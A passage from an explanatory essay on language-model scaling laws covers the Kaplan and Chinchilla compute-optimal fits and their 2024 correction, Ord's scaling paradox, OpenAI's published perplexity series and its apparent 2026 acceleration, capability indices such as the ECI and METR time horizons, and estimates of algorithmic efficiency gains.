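A transformer has no such chain along the text. The whole passage is available during training, so the chips can process every position at once, with a mask that stops each position from drawing on later tokens. The layers still run in order, but Microsoft's model has only 78 of them, while each training passage has 16,384 positions. Processing all the positions together also produces large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do best.

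Transformers have this advantage only during training, because a finished transformer also has to write text one token at a time. Some newer recurrent designs, including Mamba, restrict the formula for the summary to a form that chips can calculate in parallel during training, so the old objection to recurrent networks applies to them much less.

Increasing the batch size is a second way to use more chips. Kaplan and colleagues fitted exponents which imply that a developer with a billion times as much compute should use batches about 145 times as large, while the number of updates, which have to happen one after another, should less than double. Their recommendation to put nearly all the rest of the compute into a larger model turned out to be wrong.

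### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the shape of the network mattered little. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Scale mattered much more, and in a regular way:

loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

C is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which lowers it by 11 percent. This pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. In the formula, the loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten at some point because nobody can predict text perfectly.

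They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were both trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should mean about 3.2 times as many of each. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU,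 a set of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had erred by using a learning-rate schedule of one fixed length. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and training works best if it has shrunk by the end of the run. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule therefore performs worse than it should, which biases the comparison against short training and toward large models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets and traced the difference between the two groups' results to three other causes: how the compute used by the network's last layer was counted, a warm-up period of the wrong length, and optimizer settings that should have changed with the model's size. *Reconciling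 Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one.

### The three-term law and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

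E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training. Together they make up the reducible loss.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods supported 20. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

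| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's researchers made two mistakes. They rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. They also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of them later confirmed. The early stop explained why a confidence interval was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

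The correction supports DeepMind's main recommendation and helps explain a gap between two of its estimates. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) observes that at Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind's results imply an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters on its main dataset and 73 billion on another. The difference in data probably accounts for the smaller part of this gap, because the 40 billion came from the faulty fit. DeepMind's method of comparing models with equal compute gave 63 billion on the main dataset.

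### Dividing the budget

The best split follows from the formula and the constraint that 6 × N × D = C. Suppose a developer makes the model one percent larger and cuts the tokens by one percent, which leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter term shrinks by α percent of itself, and the data term grows by β percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with the constraint gives

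N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal in the corrected fit, both exponents are close to one half, so parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate. When N and D take these values, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants the exponent is −0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, and so removes 34 percent of it. The original constants give 30 percent. This is how the corrected formula works out from roughly Chinchilla's budget upward:

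| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 780 billion | 12.8 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the reducible loss, but this lowers the total loss by less than 3 percent and perplexity only from 7.2 to 6.8. The second removes a third of what is left, which is a smaller amount. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. If GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had all followed this law, each roughly 70-fold increase in compute from one model to the next would have removed about half of the remaining reducible loss.

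These numbers are extrapolations. The largest budget in DeepMind's equal-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and even the first row uses 200 times as much, although Chinchilla itself was a successful test at that scale. The irreducible term is a bigger problem, because its standard error is 0.03, nearly half of the reducible loss in the last row. As compute grows, this error becomes larger relative to the reducible loss, so the formula gives a less reliable estimate of how much improvement remains.

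An efficiency multiplier has the same effect in this equation as an increase in compute. If a new method makes every FLOP worth m old ones, the reducible loss becomes proportional to (mC)^(−0.178). A tenfold multiplier also removes 34 percent of that loss, without extra chips, and a twofold multiplier removes 12 percent. One of Amodei's typical small gains of 1.2-fold removes 3 percent, so a company needs about thirteen of them to equal a tenfold increase in compute. Tenfold gains also occur. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe with more than ten times the compute efficiency of the leading open-weight base models.

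Microsoft AI uses this equivalence to choose between designs. It fits a curve to the losses of a series of baseline models, trains a model with the proposed change, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. It repeats this at several sizes because the benefit of a change often fades as compute grows.

Ho and colleagues estimated that switching from the Kaplan split to DeepMind's cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022. The corrected formula gives a similar result for Gopher, whose penalty was 0.132 for too little training and only 0.050 for limited size. With a better split, Gopher could have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

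### What has changed since

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the form of the law and changed how developers use it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous, with versions that differ by up to 15.2 percent. The choice of version does not meaningfully change the fitted constants or the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

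Developers now exceed that ratio by a wide margin. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run the model for millions of users also cares about its size. By the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size can match the first row of the table above if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes about 26 percent more compute, but each use of the model takes about half as much. A model a quarter of the optimal size also takes less compute to run, but it needs about 4.5 times the training compute of the optimal model.

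Some developers were already training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter in 2024. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 2,000 and some of Google's Gemma 2 models above 1,000. Microsoft AI trained its 2026 model on about 860 tokens per active parameter.

Microsoft AI also puts the optimum at around 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, well above 20. The meaning of the law's N was clear when models used every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, the active parameters determine the compute, but the inactive ones still store what the model has learned. Microsoft's model was trained on only about 31 tokens per parameter if all of its trillion parameters are counted. The 2022 rule of thumb therefore can't be applied to current models without specifying which parameters it counts.

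The original law also assumes that every training token is new. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the number of distinct tokens from the number the model processes, so that the formula can cover repeated text, and fits this formula to five published sets of runs, including DeepMind's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes vary between experimental settings. The exponent of 0.178 likewise describes one family of transformers trained on one collection of text, and a different training recipe needs its own fit.

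### Ord's scaling paradox

A straight line on a chart can represent very poor returns if the axis for compute is logarithmic. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that this is true of AI, and that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". He calculates from the Kaplan law that, if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of the accuracy. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes about a million times as much compute. In problems that computer scientists regard as tractable, the compute needed rarely rises faster than the third power.

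Ord makes the same point about the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step brought a clear improvement but used about 70 times the resources, and in most areas of life people would expect a clear improvement from an increase that large. He thinks better algorithms divide the resources needed by a constant every year but don't change the shape of the curve.

The 20th power overstates the problem because it comes from a law with no irreducible loss. If 1.82 of the loss is unpredictability in the text itself, no method could reduce a loss of 3 to 1.5, so failing to do so isn't evidence about how well a method scales. The compute needed to shrink the reducible part of the loss rises as about the 5.6th power of the reduction. A power law with a constant added also bends on a logarithmic chart, which weakens Ord's claim that the bend in DeepMind's curve shows its results are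 even worse than a power law. Still, the 5.6th power is steep, and the table above shows that the absolute gains shrink with each tenfold increase in compute.

His point about algorithms holds only if a multiplier is the same at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain depends on scale, better methods have changed the curve's shape as well as its position.

One reply to Ord is that the logarithm is the natural scale for compute. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor reduces the reducible loss by the same proportion wherever a developer starts. The chance of success on a particular task also tends to follow a symmetrical S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but a lopsided one against compute itself. Modern intelligence tests measure human ability on a scale chosen to produce the same S-shape. On this view, we should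 expect steady gains from exponentially growing compute, and calling them "linear" understates them.

This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "linear gains", since nobody knows how much a point on any of these scales is worth. But it doesn't make the next tenfold increase any cheaper, and Ord is objecting to the cost. Some of the regularity could also come from the way benchmarks are designed, because designers include questions of varying difficulty so that models don't reach full marks too soon.

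Another reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion with the team that built the model, explains this through compression. A model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in it, and that structure is useful for other things. The summary gives no measurements, but an example shows how this could work. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a difficult inference, such as the result of a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.022, less than half the fall from the first tenfold increase in the table, yet the model now usually gets these inferences right, where before it usually got them wrong. The real difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher was of similar size.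 By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.026 lower, and it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

Ord accepts that AI's effects in the world, and the money it earns, may grow much faster than the technical measures. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a participant raises OpenAI's argument that although costs are growing exponentially, so is the value the models deliver. The participant notes that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, the value of longer tasks can't keep up with the cost of compute that more than doubles, but finds this way of valuing tasks implausibly simple. Ord still expects scaling to matter less than it has, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward.

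## From better prediction to greater capability

Estimates of how much capability a unit of compute yields can depend on the measure of capability. During 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall several times faster than before, while combined benchmark scores stayed on their earlier trend.

### What a point of loss is worth

Loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If loss falls by 0.01 nats per token, the model gives about 1 percent more probability, on a geometric average, to the tokens that actually come next. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits.

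Bits have a practical meaning because a program can use any predictor to compress text. The program stores expected tokens in few bits and surprising ones in many, so a model's average bits per token is the size of the compressed text per token, not counting the model itself.

Losses can be compared only between models that predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Code is repetitive, so it is easier to predict than ordinary prose. OpenAI's losses on code are below 1, while DeepMind's formula for general text gives nearly 2 at similar scales, but this doesn't mean OpenAI's models are twice as good.

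### One score from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent, which hides the differences within each group. The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a smaller index of the same kind, based on maths questions:

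probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A program starts from the record of right and wrong answers and looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit it best. Two models can get comparable scores without having taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

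For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50 percent chance of success, a model of ability 1 has a 73 percent chance, and a model of ability 2 has an 88 percent chance. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The ECI works in much the same way but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15 percent higher score does not mean that it is 15 percent more capable.

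The benchmark results determine the order of the models, but the distances between their scores also depend on the formula. Suppose Epoch AI reported u = e^θ instead of θ. The odds of a correct answer would then be (u/e^b)^a, which gives the same prediction for every model and question, so no test result could show that one scale was better. But if a company's models gain one unit of θ a year, their scores rise by a constant amount each year on the first scale and grow 2.7-fold a year on the second. If the ECI rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, that regularity depends partly on the models and partly on the choice of scale.

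### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR takes its unit from outside AI. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half. This is the same kind of formula as before, except that human working time sets each task's difficulty in advance.

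METR researcher David Rein discusses how to interpret such figures in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). A horizon of nearly five hours, like that of Claude Opus 4.5, is the time a person needs for the task, and the model may finish it in minutes. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. With β = 0.6, for example, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

The natural unit of progress is a doubling of the time horizon. In its original 2025 study, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A doubling from two to four seconds counts the same as one from four to eight hours, although the two may not require the same improvement in the model.

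The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of how well compute is converted into capability. Some of the gain can come from inference compute, because METR doesn't fully specify how many tokens a model may use or how much it may spend on experiments. Long tasks are also expensive to time and check. METR now has its own combined index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

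### OpenAI's case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the oldest measure, perplexity, is still the most informative. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He argues that progress on compressors is key to understanding advances in AI, and he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common metric, partly as a basis for shared limits on development.

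Pachocki published results for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) adds the abilities Pachocki associates with them.

| Model or level | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Bits per token | Associated ability |
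|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.15 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | Solutions to long-standing open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 | New abilities that nobody can yet test for |

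A perplexity of 2.69 means that GPT-3.5 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 2, within the range Pachocki expects next, is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss. Small differences in loss per token accumulate over a passage. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token multiplies the probability that a model assigns to a typical 100-token stretch of code by e^15, or about three million.

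Pachocki acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses. Companies test on different data, and loss doesn't translate directly into performance on real tasks. Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers without reducing the perplexity of its base model. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text, and he expects that a tiny fall in loss near that limit could bring a large gain in intelligence.

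The published series also omits the compute figures needed to calculate a conversion rate. It plots loss against time, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can see that prediction improved but not how much of the improvement came from OpenAI using more compute.

### The break in February 2026

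The fall in loss has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 base models in the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model marked separately on the chart. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

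More compute is an obvious candidate, but under standard scaling laws steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten. A rough calculation shows how large an increase the new rate would require. If reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power of 0.178, as in the corrected DeepMind formula, the answer depends on the unknown floor. Starting from a loss of 0.90, effective compute would have to grow each year by these factors:

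| Assumed floor | For a fall of 0.022 a year | For a fall of 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 62 |

The exponent comes from a different collection of text, so only the rough size of these numbers matters. The first column is more surprising, because the loss of OpenAI's base models fell as if their effective compute were growing by at most 50% a year, while physical compute in the industry's largest training runs was growing about 5-fold a year, even before counting improvements in methods. The rate since February is fast but not extraordinary if the floor is 0.4 or lower, but with a floor of 0.6 it would require an enormous improvement in compute, methods or both.

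GPT-4.5's results also suggest that the slow period is what needs explaining. It probably used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its loss was only about 0.034 lower, at 0.876. Even if the floor were as high as 0.68, the same formula would predict a fall of nearly 0.10. The compute estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be far off to explain the difference.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that covers both periods. According to gw, people who follow the industry already knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and move quickly to larger runs, because it already had far more compute than its earlier base models had used.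 gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that it is the explanation other theories have to beat.

This account combines more compute with better methods, and it fits the numbers well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or a little over 0.04 a year, which lies between METR's two rates. If the account is right, the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki reports that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. If that were the main cause, the fall could continue or steepen, but a few models from less than a year are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

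### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern but doubts it, while noting that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set makes the level of the loss uncertain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because they all predict the same text and an unusually hard file raises the loss for every model. The comparisons could still be misleading if a few files happened to suit the newest models.

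The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 different tokens, and GPT-4o switched to one with about 200,000. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each covers more text. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change may have hidden progress between GPT-4 and its successors, including GPT-4.5. But it came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

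Ord also objects to the use of code as the test. Developers have been emphasising code more in training, so newer models could do better on this test without improving as much at predicting other text. In that case, better training data would explain the fall, but part of the gain would be specialisation in code.

Evidence from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, makes this less worrying. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text dated from after the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted for their different tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to how loss related to the ECI. OpenAI's curve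 might still look different on novels or news articles, because OpenAI may have shifted its training further towards code than these developers did.

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the curve runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. It provides only a partial check from another company because Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

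Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR suggests the two companies differ partly because OpenAI's curve had been fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. A fault in OpenAI's test set could not have produced the change in Anthropic's curve, but Anthropic's weaker acceleration gives no reason to think the whole industry sped up sevenfold.

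### When loss and capability disagree

OpenAI's models became far more useful between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, yet the loss of their base models changed little. Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index (figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

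These pairs show that base-model loss alone can't fully rank finished models. They don't refute Pachocki's view that later training harnesses what pretraining has produced, since a good base model can matter even when two finished models built on it differ greatly. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Ivanov's sample, loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variation in ECI, although capability at a given loss has kept rising.

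A company can also change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that adjustments to training could raise the loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability, but it could be extremely capable at everything else.

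The break in 2026 presents the same disagreement in a different form. According to METR, neither the ECI nor the MCI accelerated when OpenAI's loss did. This can't be put down to the arbitrary spacing of the ECI. Suppose capability depended only on loss, through some smooth function g. By the chain rule,

rate of capability gain = −g′(loss) × rate at which loss falls

Loss is the same immediately before and after the break, so g′ is too. If loss suddenly falls seven times as fast, capability must also rise seven times as fast, whatever smooth scale we use. Changing the scale can curve a straight line, but it can't remove a sudden bend. Either something else also determines capability, or the ECI and OpenAI's loss track different models.

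METR researchers proposed in a preliminary note on 5 December, reported by Techkoll, that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. They think progress on this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, which would explain why scores rose before 2026. It would explain why scores didn't accelerate in 2026 only if these gains slowed as pretraining improved. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from this work to pretraining, but the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis.

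A simpler explanation for part of the mismatch may be that the ECI frontier consists of the best models from any company, while the loss series covers only OpenAI. A company that is catching up can improve quickly without raising the frontier. Comparing OpenAI's loss with the ECI scores of its own models would be a better test, though there have been few models since February.

### Epoch's test for faster progress

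Growth in the ECI had already sped up once, in 2024. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether this acceleration was real, using the ECI, METR's time horizon, its own maths index and WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To avoid favouring curves that only matched past data, it fitted them to the earlier results, compared their predictions with later ones, and repeated this as each new result came in. It judged the curves mainly by how accurately they predicted the following six months.

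On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

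Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling counted as constant progress. Measured in hours, the same doubling would look like acceleration, and nearly any successful period would pass the test. Using the logarithm makes the result more convincing, but it is still a choice to count each doubling as equal progress.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such constraints. WeirdML V2 may also not be a real exception, because only about a year of its results came from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

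Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the other three. They draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can often check answers automatically and developers have deliberately improved their models. Because the three measures have so much in common, they do not independently confirm that AI as a whole accelerated. Epoch makes the same point about tasks that are harder to check.

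The date of the acceleration also depends on the company. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar break only in late 2025. In each case the rate of improvement roughly doubled and then stayed about constant. If both companies were adopting large-scale RL for reasoning, this was a single acceleration that happened at different times in different companies. Multiplying the two increases would wrongly suggest that progress was now four times as fast.

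### Does intelligence have a unit?

Pachocki's table pairs values of the loss with particular abilities, but OpenAI filled in the abilities after seeing what its models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Pachocki also cannot specify the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. Scaling laws can predict the next value of the loss, but researchers still have to learn from experience which abilities come with it.

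The step from better prediction to greater capability is hard to forecast partly because long tasks magnify the effects of small changes in loss. In a proof with 50 crucial steps, all of which must be right, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 8 percent of attempts, while one that gets each right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 61 percent. If only one token in a hundred is crucial, this improvement reduces the average loss by about 0.0004, far too little to notice on OpenAI's chart. Loss is an even poorer guide when a model can find and correct its mistakes, because it then doesn't need to get every step right the first time.

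A single capability score removes the need to predict particular abilities, but it is useful only if abilities rise together closely enough for one number to represent them. It works well for broad comparisons between generations, because a much newer model is usually better at nearly everything. It works less well for measuring how much a particular method adds. RL on programming may raise the ECI by several points while leaving other abilities almost unchanged, and the size of the rise depends on how many programming benchmarks the index includes.

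A model's capability measured in hours of human work depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

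Naam concludes that the popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. However, the comparison does not distinguish between two possible errors. The extrapolation may be wrong even for the kind of task METR uses, or it may be right for those tasks but not for research inside a company, where goals are less clear and success is harder to check. In the second case, an hour of benchmark work would not be the same unit as an hour of company research. If both horizons had grown at the same rate, a constant 33-fold gap between them would not affect an estimate of how quickly capability rises with compute. The slower growth inside OpenAI is therefore the more serious problem for anyone using time horizons to measure that rate.

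## How fast the conversion has improved

Estimates of the efficiency multiplier's growth range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. They vary so much because almost nobody runs the experiment that would measure it directly, which is to train a model using methods from several years ago with a modern compute budget and test how capable it is. Researchers have to infer the result from models that developers trained for other reasons.

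### Retraining to an old result

The simplest method takes a result that some system reached in the past and measures how little compute later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI with AlexNet. Their target was its accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1 percent when a network may name five candidates for each picture. They trained later networks from public code until each reached the target, and counted the operations:

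efficiency gain = FLOP AlexNet needed / FLOP the later network needed

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes over the images and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold gain in efficiency. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. The rate was nearly the same for a higher target, the accuracy of a network called ResNet-50.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The method also measures gains only after a capability exists. It leaves out the large advance AlexNet itself made, because nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought their figure was probably too low, and argued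 that a new capability might amount to a gain of 100-fold or more.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar comparison for language, using nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy whose model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training the model costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Of this 600-fold saving over seven years, the post attributes about 6-fold to cheaper hardware and, as a guess, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips. The remaining 40-fold works out to a factor of 1.7 a year, the same as for AlexNet.

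Another way to measure progress is to hold compute constant and see how much the result improved. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU. Using the scores of other GPT models to convert that difference into compute implies that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year.

### Adding time to the scaling law

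Researchers can avoid retraining by fitting one formula to many published models. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and found that effective compute doubled about every nine months, with an interval from 3.6 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language in 2024. They started from DeepMind's scaling law and dropped the irreducible loss, which their data could not determine. They then let the other two terms shrink every year:

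loss = (A/N^α) × exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−b(Y − Y₀))

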